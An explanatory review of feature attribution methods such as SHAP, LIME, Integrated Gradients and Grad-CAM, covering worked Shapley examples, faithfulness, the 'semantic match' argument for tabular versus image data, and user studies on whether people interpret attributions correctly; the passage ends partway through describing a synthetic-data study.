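# Whether users correctly interpret feature attributions in image and tabular models

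## What a feature attribution states

A feature attribution is a set of numbers used to explain a machine-learning model's output for one particular input. Each part of the input gets a number for how much it contributed to the output. A bank's model, for example, might take a row of a table with an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. A vision model might take a photograph and return a score for the label "dog". Developers use attributions to find faults in their models. Doctors, house buyers and other people with no training in machine learning are shown them as explanations, usually in a chart or a coloured picture.

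The best-known feature attribution methods date from 2013 to 2017, and much of the research since then has been about whether their numbers are right. Whether users draw true conclusions about the model from those numbers is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing what the numbers mean.

### One input, one model, one output

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined an attribution as a list of contributions to a prediction, one per input feature, relative to a *baseline* input. The baseline represents absence, much as people who blame an event on a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. A model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose which values represent absence, such as an all-black image, an average row, or rows drawn at random from a dataset.

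The output that a feature attribution explains has to be a single number. A classifier with a thousand labels produces a thousand scores for every photograph, and each score has its own attribution.

An attribution is a *local* explanation, which covers a single case. A *global* explanation describes the model over a whole dataset. SAGE, for example, scores each feature by how much it adds to the model's overall predictive performance (see the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Neither kind can replace the other because, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out, a feature can matter across the dataset but not in a particular case, or vice versa.

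### How the methods obtain their scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the usual choice for tabular data. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. When no feature values are known, the best guess is the average output, or base value. As the features are revealed one at a time, the expected output moves from the base value to the actual output, and each feature is credited with the change that occurs when it is revealed.

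The steps depend on the order, though. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* has an example with a model of survival on the *Titanic*, in which the contributions of fare and cabin class even switched sign from one ordering to another. SHAP therefore averages each feature's step over all possible orderings. In symbols, the score of feature *i* among *d* features is

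$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over every subset of the other features, *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before *i* in a random ordering. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software usually works from a sample of them. For models built from decision trees there is a fast exact method.

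Another textbook chapter, *Shapley Values*, explains a model's prediction of an apartment's price. The model predicts €300,000 for this apartment and an average of €310,000 across all apartments. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. The four contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average.

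LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. In a photograph, the parts are *super-pixels*, contiguous patches of similar pixels, and LIME removes a patch by turning it grey. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain how some models behave, such as one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

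Gradient methods measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in each input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast a label's score would change with a tiny change in each pixel, dropped the sign, and kept the largest value among the pixel's colour channels. This method needs no baseline, and its scores do not sum to any particular quantity. It goes wrong where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it produced the whole output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and its scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs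 at those two points.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts further inside the network. The convolutional networks it studied turn a picture into stacks of small grids, and each grid marks where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen label's score, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. In two of these networks, the result was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched over the picture. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. The map is therefore coarse by construction, and it leaves out evidence against the label. It does distinguish between labels. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" fell on the cat and the map for "boxer" fell on the dog.

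### A Shapley example in full

Take a model with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and the formula

f = 2a + 3b + 4ab

The last term is an interaction, which contributes only when both inputs are present. The baseline is a = b = 0, where the output is 0. The instance is a = b = 1, where the output is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, so there are nine points to divide between the inputs.

Two inputs can be added in two orders. Adding *a* first raises the output by 2, from 0 to 2, and then adding *b* raises it by 7, from 2 to 9. Adding *b* first raises the output by 3, from 0 to 3, and then adding *a* raises it by 6, from 3 to 9. Each input's score is its average increase, which is (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 for *a* and (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 for *b*. The scores sum to 9, the total increase in output. Each score is the input's own term plus half of the interaction.

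Removing *a* while keeping *b* lowers the output from 9 to 3, a fall of 6, although the score of *a* is 4. The numbers differ because the Shapley score is the average of what *a* adds when *b* is present, which is 6, and what it adds on its own, which is 2. Similarly, removing only *b* lowers the output by 7, although its score is 5. The two falls add up to 13, more than the entire output, because each removal eliminates the whole interaction term. *Shapley Values* warns in capitals against a closely related belief, that the score is the change in the prediction when the feature is removed from the model.

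A different instance has different scores. At a = 1 and b = 0 the output is 2, *a* gets 2 and *b* gets 0, although the model plainly uses *b*. And even for the original instance, another baseline or another method gives another answer:

| Method and setting | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline a = b = 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Shapley, baseline a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
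| Gradient at a = b = 1 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| LIME-style linear fit | 4⅔ | 5⅔ | 10⅓ |

The linear fit in the last row gives a weight of 1 to the instance itself, ½ to each of the two cases with one input missing, and ¼ to the empty case. Other weights would change the coefficients. All the rows are correct, since each measures something slightly different about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey draw the same conclusion from an even simpler model, the product of two inputs.

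In real data, the choice of baseline can change the explanation a reader takes from an attribution. *Shapley Values* describes a model that predicts the sex of penguins and gives one male Adelie penguin a low probability of being female. Most of the bird's measurements lowered this probability when the baseline was penguins of all species, but body weight was the reason for it when the baseline was only other Adelie penguins.

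### How the scores reach the reader

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes three common charts for tabular data. A bar chart gives each feature one bar, which points right for a positive score and left for a negative one. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end to show how the scores add up from the base value to the prediction. For the apartment, the bars start at €310,000, rise to €340,000 with the park and €350,000 with the floor area, then fall to €300,000 with the cat ban. A force plot packs the positive scores against one side of the prediction and the negative scores against the other, as if pushing it.

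Bar charts of feature attributions can look alike but show different kinds of score. Collaris and colleagues note that a LIME score reads as a rate of change, roughly how much the output changes when the feature value changes, while a SHAP score is a share of the prediction.

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, too many to show as bars, so image attributions appear as a *heatmap* (or saliency map), with the scores drawn as colours over the picture. LIME explanations usually leave the highest-scoring patches visible and grey out the rest. Before displaying the scores, software may drop their signs, clip the extremes, smooth the values or hide everything below a threshold. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report these steps and what counted as a feature, because scores for pixels are not comparable with scores for patches.

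### The literal content

At most, a feature attribution assigns part of a particular input a share of a particular model's output, relative to a particular baseline and under a particular method. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM assign only a score, because they have no baseline and their scores do not divide up the output.

A feature attribution does not describe what would happen if the feature changed, how the model treats other inputs, or what causes things in the world outside the model, though readers often draw conclusions about all three. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, observe that a gradient describes sensitivity to tiny changes and that SHAP describes a value in a game. Calling either one the "importance" of a feature is a further claim that needs its own justification.

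### Faithfulness

An attribution is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what drives the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argued that an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasoning.

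They also argued for asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

It is hard to measure how faithful an attribution is to the model. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how much the label's score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM had highlighted the patches that changed it most. The rank correlation was 0.254, which was higher than for the older methods they tried, one of which reached 0.168, but still weak. Covering patches is also a rough test, because it produces images unlike any in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open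 problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the proxies they use instead can lead to different conclusions.

Zhou and colleagues tested attribution methods on images where they had largely determined which features the network would use. They randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of birds, so that the bird itself did not predict the label. They then altered the pictures in one class, for instance with a watermark or a blur. A network that scored above 95% had to be relying almost entirely on the alteration, so a faithful heatmap should have put nearly all of its colour there. None of the five methods they tried did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region, but that region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random heatmap would have scored about 40%.

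A false belief about a model can therefore come from an unfaithful attribution or from a reader misinterpreting a correct one. Suppose one of those heatmaps colours a bird's wing, and a viewer concludes that the network used the wing. The viewer has read the map as anyone would, but the map is unfaithful. In the worked example, the score of 4 for *a* is a correct Shapley value, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that removing *a* would lower the output by 4.

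When a user draws a wrong conclusion from an attribution, it is sometimes unclear whether the method or the reader is at fault. On a plateau, for example, the gradient method gives a feature an attribution of zero, which is correct as a slope but wrong as a measure of the feature's contribution. Who is at fault depends on which of the two the display was said to show. A user study that shows people attributions from an ordinary network and checks their conclusions against the network's behaviour tests the method and the reader together. To test them separately, the experimenter needs a model whose workings are already known, such as a short formula or a network trained on data with planted watermarks.

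## Features with and without a predefined meaning

Each bar in a SHAP chart is labelled with the name of a table column, such as "age" or "debts", but a person looking at a red patch on a photograph has to decide what it represents. In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) argued that this difference determines when people can rely on feature attributions. Their paper is a conceptual argument about medicine and contains no data. Other researchers had doubted whether hospitals should use such explanations at all, and Cinà and colleagues replied that these doubts apply to images but not to patient records.

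### The argument

Nobody can tell what a network has learned by looking at its weights. Cinà and colleagues hold that a heatmap, which is also only a grid of numbers, is just as opaque until someone gives it a meaning. They start from the premise that people can interpret a score only if they know what it refers to.

Cinà and colleagues call a single entry of the input a *low-level feature*. In a table, the column defines what that entry means. Their example is systolic blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts. A value of 180 means something to a doctor whatever the other columns contain. Clinical protocols define many such measurements, and most other columns refer to ordinary concepts, so the low-level features in a hospital table have a meaning before anyone trains a model.

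A pixel is a low-level feature too, but it has no meaning of its own. A brown pixel could belong to a dog, a sofa or a shadow. People recognise things only in patterns of many pixels, which the paper calls *high-level features*. Anyone reading a heatmap therefore has to group the coloured pixels into something familiar, such as a dog's head.

The last premise is that the pattern a person sees may not be the one the model uses. The paper reprints a chest X-ray to which a network gave an 85% probability of pneumonia, with a heatmap over the area that contributed most. A doctor who notices cloudy tissue there cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to the cloudiness, an edge, or some regularity that has no name. Viewers can easily forget this when the map is laid over the picture, because they immediately recognise what lies under the colour and assume it is the reason.

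If the premises hold, people can use attribution scores for columns with a predefined meaning as they are, but should not rely on a heatmap until someone has checked their interpretation of it against the model.

### The husky and the flute

The paper's main illustration comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). It shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the husky map, which highlights the snout and paw, would probably conclude that the network recognises huskies by those features. The flute map undermines that conclusion because it highlights the same features, which are not evidence of a flute.

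Rudin argued that a heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. She also objected to publishing maps only for the correct label. A method that gives the same map for every label would look convincing in such a paper even if the model were always wrong.

The figure shows a single photograph with one kind of heatmap, and some methods do distinguish between labels. Grad-CAM, for instance, produced different maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph, but those animals were in different places. When two labels depend on the same part of a picture, even faithful maps can coincide. Suppose a network detects a muzzle, which raises the score for "husky" and lowers the score for "flute". A method that drops the signs of the attributions will correctly colour the muzzle on both maps. A user would be wrong to read the colour on the flute map as evidence *for*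 a flute.

A heatmap can be good evidence of what a model ignores even when it doesn't show much about what the model detects. In another well-known husky example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, their LIME explanation highlighted the snow behind the animal and left out the dog. Viewers could see that something was wrong without knowing exactly what the classifier had learned, and the paper describes the cue as snow "or light background at the bottom". Rudin also accepts using heatmaps to see what a model ignores.

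*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, criticizes heatmaps for often highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and other things unrelated to the disease, but if a model relies on pen marks, a faithful heatmap should highlight them, and that is useful for a reader to know. Maps that look medically sensible for the wrong reason are more dangerous. Some methods mostly trace edges, whatever the model has learned. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* warns that dermatologists could mistake such a map for clinical reasoning, because they look for signs of melanoma at the border of a lesion. In that study's images, however, most of the methods missed the borders.

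### Semantic match

Cinà and colleagues use the term *semantic match* for agreement between what a person takes an explanation to show and the cases in which the model produces that explanation. Their diagram shows two routes from an explanation to cases in the world. The first leads to the model inputs and outputs that give rise to the explanation. In the second, the reader translates the explanation into a concept and identifies the cases where that concept applies. The two match if both routes lead to the same cases.

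In symbols, let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* an output and *M* the attribution method, so that *M(f, x, y)* is an explanation. A person looks at one explanation, *e*, and forms a hypothesis θ about what it shows. Two sets of cases then matter:

$$E = \{(x,y) : M(f,x,y) \text{ is similar to } e\}, \qquad T = \{(x,y) : \theta \text{ holds}\}$$

A semantic match requires similar explanations to arise wherever the reader's concept applies (T ⊆ E) and only there (E ⊆ T).

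The paper uses a classifier of animal pictures as an example. Someone sees the heatmap for a dog and supposes that it highlights the tail. To test E ⊆ T, they collect pictures with similar heatmaps and check whether those heatmaps also highlight tails. To test T ⊆ E, they collect pictures of animals with tails and check whether the heatmaps are similar. These pictures can include other animals, such as panthers, since the network may use tails for more than one label.

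In Rudin's example, a case is a photograph with a label. The reader hypothesizes that the heatmap shows the dog's face as a reason for the label "husky". But the same photograph with the label "flute" produces nearly the same heatmap, and the hypothesis makes no sense for that label, so E ⊆ T fails.

The requirement T ⊆ E is demanding because the translation must work across cases, so a true statement about one prediction isn't enough for a semantic match. For example, a network might recognise some dogs by their tails and others by their ears. The tail could then have mattered in one picture even though many other pictures with tails have quite different heatmaps. The paper also doesn't specify how similar two explanations have to be, which anyone designing a numerical test would have to decide.

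Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can match a human concept and still misrepresent the model. For example, software could find dogs' heads and colour them red without ever using the classifier. The reading "dog's head" would fully satisfy both requirements but reveal nothing about the classifier.

### Judging one patient's prediction

The critics they were answering included Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* in 2021. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the criticism in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*: explanations can help people study a model's behaviour in general, but not judge its prediction for one patient, because users often cannot tell whether a single explanation is sensible and fall back on unwarranted intuition. In a talk covered by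 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

Cinà and colleagues accept this criticism for heatmaps but not for health records. Suppose a hospital's risk model gives systolic blood pressure the highest score for one patient. The score refers only to systolic blood pressure, which any trained user understands, so the column's name provides the semantic match and the user has no pattern to identify. The doctor can then judge whether the predicted risk makes sense. It may if the pressure is worrying, but it may not if the doctor knows that the pressure is a by-product of medication that they can control.

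In 2023 the Amsterdam University Medical Center was using a device of this kind, Pacmed Critical, which predicts complications after patients leave intensive care. It lists the columns that contributed most and colours them by whether they raised or lowered the risk. (Pacmed, the company behind the device, is one of Cinà's listed affiliations.)

The reply shows that a doctor can ask a sensible question about a table attribution, but not that the doctor will answer it correctly. A doctor who discounts the risk because medication caused the high blood pressure is assuming that the model has not already accounted for the medication. The model may well have done so if the medication is recorded in another column or can be inferred from other columns. The doctor is still relying on intuition about the model, so part of the criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues also applies to tables.

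### Engineered and correlated columns

The contrast between pixels and columns is clearest when each column is a separate, raw measurement. Many columns are neither.

Software often converts a table's columns before explaining a prediction. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) notes that tables can often do without the conversion that pixels need, because people already understand the columns. But explanation methods that switch features on and off must define "off" for a number, and they commonly do this by dividing the column into ranges. A food with 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams might fall in a range from 50 to 80. The feature is then on for any food in that range and off for all others, including sugar-free foods and pure sugar. A reader who sees a positive score beside "sugar" may assume that more sugar would raise the output further, but the score is only for being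 in that range.

Columns with categories can also be awkward to explain because models often need a separate yes-or-no column for each category, a conversion known as one-hot encoding. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) generated sentences from the SHAP scores of a model that predicts which customers will leave a phone company. One sentence described a customer's contract as *not* month-to-month and *not* one-year, leaving the reader to work out what kind it was. Merging the columns again before writing the explanation would make it easier to read but, according to the paper, less faithful to the model.

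Correlated columns cause a deeper problem because even a clearly named column can receive credit for information the model got from another column. Suppose a hospital table records creatinine, a waste product filtered by the kidneys, in two columns, A and B, with different units. A model reads only column A and outputs 2 if the value is high and 0 if it is normal. Half of the patients have a high value, so the average output is 1. For a patient with a high value, the output is one point above average, and SHAP divides that point among the columns.

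If the method uses the expected output given the columns revealed so far, revealing either column reveals the creatinine level. The column revealed first scores 1, and averaging over the two orderings gives each column ½, even though the model never reads column B. If the method instead fills in a hidden column with random values from the dataset, regardless of the other column, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Knowing what creatinine is does not help a reader tell which calculation produced the chart.

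Rudin describes a real dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of what a model without race does. Rudin concluded that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond those correlations. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues more generally that explanation models often depend on different variables from the models they explain. The dispute was about faithfulness, because everyone knew what "race" and "age" meant but not which of them the tool used.

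### Columns that readers do not understand

A column may have a careful definition that the reader doesn't know. Cinà and colleagues call semantic match user-dependent for this reason, and they limit their claim about blood pressure to users with enough training. Other work often sets a lower standard. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) reviewed papers from 19 conferences and journals and found no agreed meaning for "interpretable feature". The term usually covered features that people had created, or whose reference people could understand at least superficially. Few of the papers dealt with tabular data.

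*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a column. The researchers recruited 1,440 adults online, and each rated three of nine columns from hiring, lending and medicine, such as debt, body mass index, personality score and tumour stage. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the half of the data used to build the questionnaire, the average response to "I know what this feature represents" was 4.03 for numerical columns and 3.56 for categorical ones.

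Statistical analysis separated the questions into one group about what the column means and how it is measured, and another about whether it is a sensible and fair basis for the prediction. The two groups correlated at 0.53 for numerical columns and 0.66 for categorical ones, so people who felt they understood a column also tended to approve of its use, but far from always.

In late 2025 the same team applied the questionnaire to two public datasets, one on phone customers and one used to predict smoking from medical measurements. *Improving Explanations* was a pilot with 54 respondents and about 14 ratings per column. The lowest-rated columns were "hearing (left)" in the medical data and "Partner" in the phone data. Both names use everyday words, and Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people did not know how the values were coded. The low ratings may also reflect doubts about relevance,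 because a column's rating averages all the questions, including those about whether it should influence the prediction. Someone could understand "hearing" and still rate it low because it seems an odd way to identify smokers.

Abbreviations such as ALT and GTP, two liver enzymes, also appeared in the pilot and would need to be spelled out for the public. One generated explanation included a "tenure of 6487.79" with no unit.

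A larger study followed in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026). For each dataset, the team trained one model on the five most informative columns and another on the five best-understood columns from a longer list of informative ones. The two models were almost equally accurate. In the medical data, the second model used age and weight instead of GTP and serum creatinine.

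Sixty people then compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the version with better-understood columns was 64.5% for the phone data and about 71.5% for the medical data. Another 59 people rated the explanations separately, on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with better-understood columns scored only 1.03 and 0.08 points higher, respectively, and neither difference was statistically significant. The direct comparison probably made a small difference easier to notice. The study measured only perceived understanding, not whether participants drew more accurate conclusions about the model.

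### Knowing the column and knowing the score

A reader who knows exactly what a column records may still not know what its attribution score means. Cinà and colleagues explicitly claim only that the user knows what the importance belongs to, regardless of how the method calculated it or whether the amount is sensible.

A column's value means the same thing regardless of the values in other columns, but its score can change with them. In the earlier worked example, the Shapley score of *b* is 5 when both inputs are 1, but it would be 3 if *a* were 0. Two patients with the same systolic pressure of 180 can get different scores for it because they differ in age or kidney function.

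A doctor also can't tell from the score whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's blood pressure did. Sarpong and Commey classify this as a causal question, which most attribution methods can answer only under assumptions that papers rarely state and that hold even less often in real data.

### Pixel groups, learned features and combinations of columns

Whether an input is an image or a table is only a rough guide to whether its scores are readable. Cinà and colleagues place text somewhere in between, because some words have a meaning of their own while others depend on context. In a time series, each value may be clear while how the values change is hard to grasp. People can also turn an image into a table. Before neural networks could process raw pixels, researchers measured features such as the cell nuclei in images of breast tumours and gave the measurements to a model. *Deep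 Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental software, favours systems that output the outline of the bone and the measured distance. A dentist would measure the same quantities and can check and correct them by eye.

The term "high-level feature" is also broad, covering groups of pixels, features a network has learned, and combinations of table columns. Readers can misinterpret each of these in a different way.

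A **pixel group** is a region of one picture. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that attribution scores often belong to groups of inputs, such as the patches into which LIME divides an image. The reader can see which pixels a patch contains, but the score doesn't show which property of those pixels mattered. A patch over a dog's ear has a colour, a texture, a shape and a position, and the model may have used any of these. The patch also has no counterpart in the next photograph, so the reader cannot look it up there.

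A **learned feature** is a pattern that a network formed in training and can detect in many pictures. The network's weights define it exactly, by determining how strongly any picture activates it, but it has no name until people or software give it one, usually based on the pictures that activate it most. *FaCT* (2025) used an automatic method that picks the common English word whose pattern of activation is most similar to the feature's in CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Such a method can always return the nearest word, even if no word fits well. Human names can be unreliable too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of features that people named inaccurately, some with confidence and some without. A name for a learned feature is a claim about every picture that activates it, whereas a reader interpreting a pixel group has to guess what mattered in one region.

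Each column in a **combination of columns** has a meaning. In the example from Cinà and colleagues, the columns are creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of how quickly the kidneys filter blood, and certain values of the two together indicate a stage of kidney damage. A SHAP chart gives each column a bar. If both bars are long, a doctor may conclude that the model has detected kidney damage, but a model that only adds a contribution from each column could produce the same chart. Laboratories also usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so two long bars may largely reflect one measurement.

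An explanation can state a combination of features outright instead of leaving the reader to infer it. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) defines a concept in tabular data as a coherent interaction of particular values in a few columns. Its counterexample is a model that predicts financial risk from an applicant ID between 1000 and 5000 together with a time after noon. Each condition is clear, but a loan officer would not recognise the combination as a concept. The reader can infer from the lack of a human concept that the model has probably learned an accidental pattern in the data.

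## What counts as a correct reading, and how studies measure it

Researchers can judge whether a reading is correct by comparing it with either the attribution or the model. A person who reports the displayed scores accurately has read the attribution correctly but may still be wrong about the model.

Doctors and developers mostly want to know about the model, so the more useful measure is *interpretive accuracy*, or how often the conclusions a person draws from an attribution are true of the model. But people draw many kinds of conclusion, and someone who is good at one kind may be bad at another. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, therefore suggest replacing the general question of whether someone understands an AI system with questions about what the person can do. For example, a rejected job applicant may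 only need to judge whether a protected attribute influenced the decision, while a developer repairing the system needs to know what to change.

### Six abilities

User studies of attributions test at least six abilities, and papers often call all of them "understanding".

| Ability | Typical question | Answer key | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the displayed scores | Which feature has the largest score? | The display | 25% with four options |
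| Knowing what the display leaves out | Can you tell from this chart whether a smaller debt would change the output? | The definition of the method | 50% for yes or no |
| Forward simulation | What will the model output for this input? | The model's output | 50% with two equally common outputs |
| Predicting the effect of a change | What will the output be if this value changes? | The model's output for the changed input | 50% if half of the changes alter the output |
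| Stating the rule | What does the model use to tell the classes apart? | The model's rule, if someone knows it | No fixed level |
| Noticing a faulty model | Which of these two models has a fault? | A fault that the researchers planted | 50% with two models |

Studies often test the first ability to screen participants and don't report it as a result. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked each participant three questions about reading heatmaps, with four options each, and excluded anyone who failed twice. A low score on the main task is then less likely to mean that someone didn't know what the colours stood for. But the results describe people who have passed a short lesson, and Speith and colleagues warn that a heatmap without a label or description may mean nothing to a layperson.

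Researchers can test whether users read too much into a display by asking about information it leaves out. They can grade the answers without running the model, because the correct answers follow from how the attribution method works. The quiz also needs questions that the display can answer, since otherwise a person could get full marks by always answering "cannot tell".

Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, is a common test but easy to design badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for a test case can read off the answer. To avoid this, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmap studies, found that people with heatmaps usually beat random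 guessing. But people can often do that from the picture alone, so a study also needs a comparison with people who get no heatmap.

To test whether people understand the effect of a change, researchers can edit an input and ask what the model will do, or have participants do the editing. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants rewrote hotel reviews to make a model less confident in its original label. This task has no chance score to compare against, so the study compared participants who had explanations with a group that had none. With a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, participants who had seen the weights lowered its confidence more. With BERT, a neural language model, popular local explanations gave no such advantage.

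The choice of answer key can reverse the result of this kind of test. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) scored the same answers about changed table rows twice, once against the AI's output and once against what the explanation implied. In one condition, people who worked backwards from feature attributions were right 71.4% of the time by the explanation and 44.9% by the AI. They had apparently followed the explanation fairly well, but it misled them about the model. In another condition the two figures were 55.8% and 50.3%, so misreading the explanation was more of the problem there.

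Tests of whether people notice a faulty model vary most in what counts as success. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a start-up and rated a dog classifier's readiness for sale from one to five. Their ratings depend on both whether they spotted a fault and how much they thought it mattered. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a stricter design, first used by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people choose between two models with similar accuracy, one of which has a bug.

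*Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers made the same decisions on five images, and only their explanations differed. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time. The researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, a selection nobody makes in advance outside the laboratory. A participant could therefore do well by choosing whichever heatmap looked most sensible, which is a test of plausibility.

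### Ratings, trust and joint accuracy

Many studies ask people how well they understand but don't test whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation displays, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's predictions by 0.26 points, although the predictions were the same. One of the texts mentioned that heatmaps had improved factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could raise trust without teaching anyone to read a heatmap.

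People can feel they understand an explanation better without doing better when tested on it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that scores a feature by removing it. In two studies, participants reported understanding a written Occlusion-1 explanation better than a SHAP chart. The researchers found no evidence that either method had an advantage when participants had to recognise the correct definition of the explanation.

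Kares and colleagues compared ratings, abilities and computed measures. Their 166 participants, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw heatmaps from one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM, or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like traced edges. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of one class with their heatmaps, estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

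Satisfaction and trust did not differ between the groups. People with Grad-CAM made the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They misjudged 37% of the individual images, compared with 39% and 40% in the other groups, and only the difference from LIME was statistically significant. However, Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven computed measures.

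Better scores on the computed measures sometimes went with worse estimates. Deletion, a measure of faithfulness, blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the label's probability falls. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the methods. Insertion, another such measure, restores the same pixels to a blurred picture. With LIME, better insertion scores went with worse estimates. A developer could therefore choose a different heatmap method depending on whether they judged by user satisfaction, user accuracy or computed scores.

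After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. Participants then misjudged more than a third of the images. The study can rank the three methods, but it had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show that any of them helped.

Joint accuracy, the accuracy of decisions that a person makes with a model's help, measures even less directly whether the person read an attribution correctly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 user studies and sorted their measures by what a person had to get right: the task, the model's output, or whether the model had made an error. Joint accuracy belongs to the first group, so a radiologist who ignores every heatmap and diagnoses well alone will raise it. A radiologist who correctly works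 out what a poor model is doing may still miss the disease. Reliance, meaning how often people follow the model, belongs to the third group. It is a good sign only if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### A test with a known rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) knew the exact rule because they invented both the data and the "AI". They generated jagged lines of 200 points, each a random walk with a bump added over 30 points at a random place. An upward bump put the line in Class A and a downward bump put it in Class B. The bump was hard to find by eye because the random walk had peaks and valleys of a similar size. A heatmap over the line showed where the bump was but not its direction.

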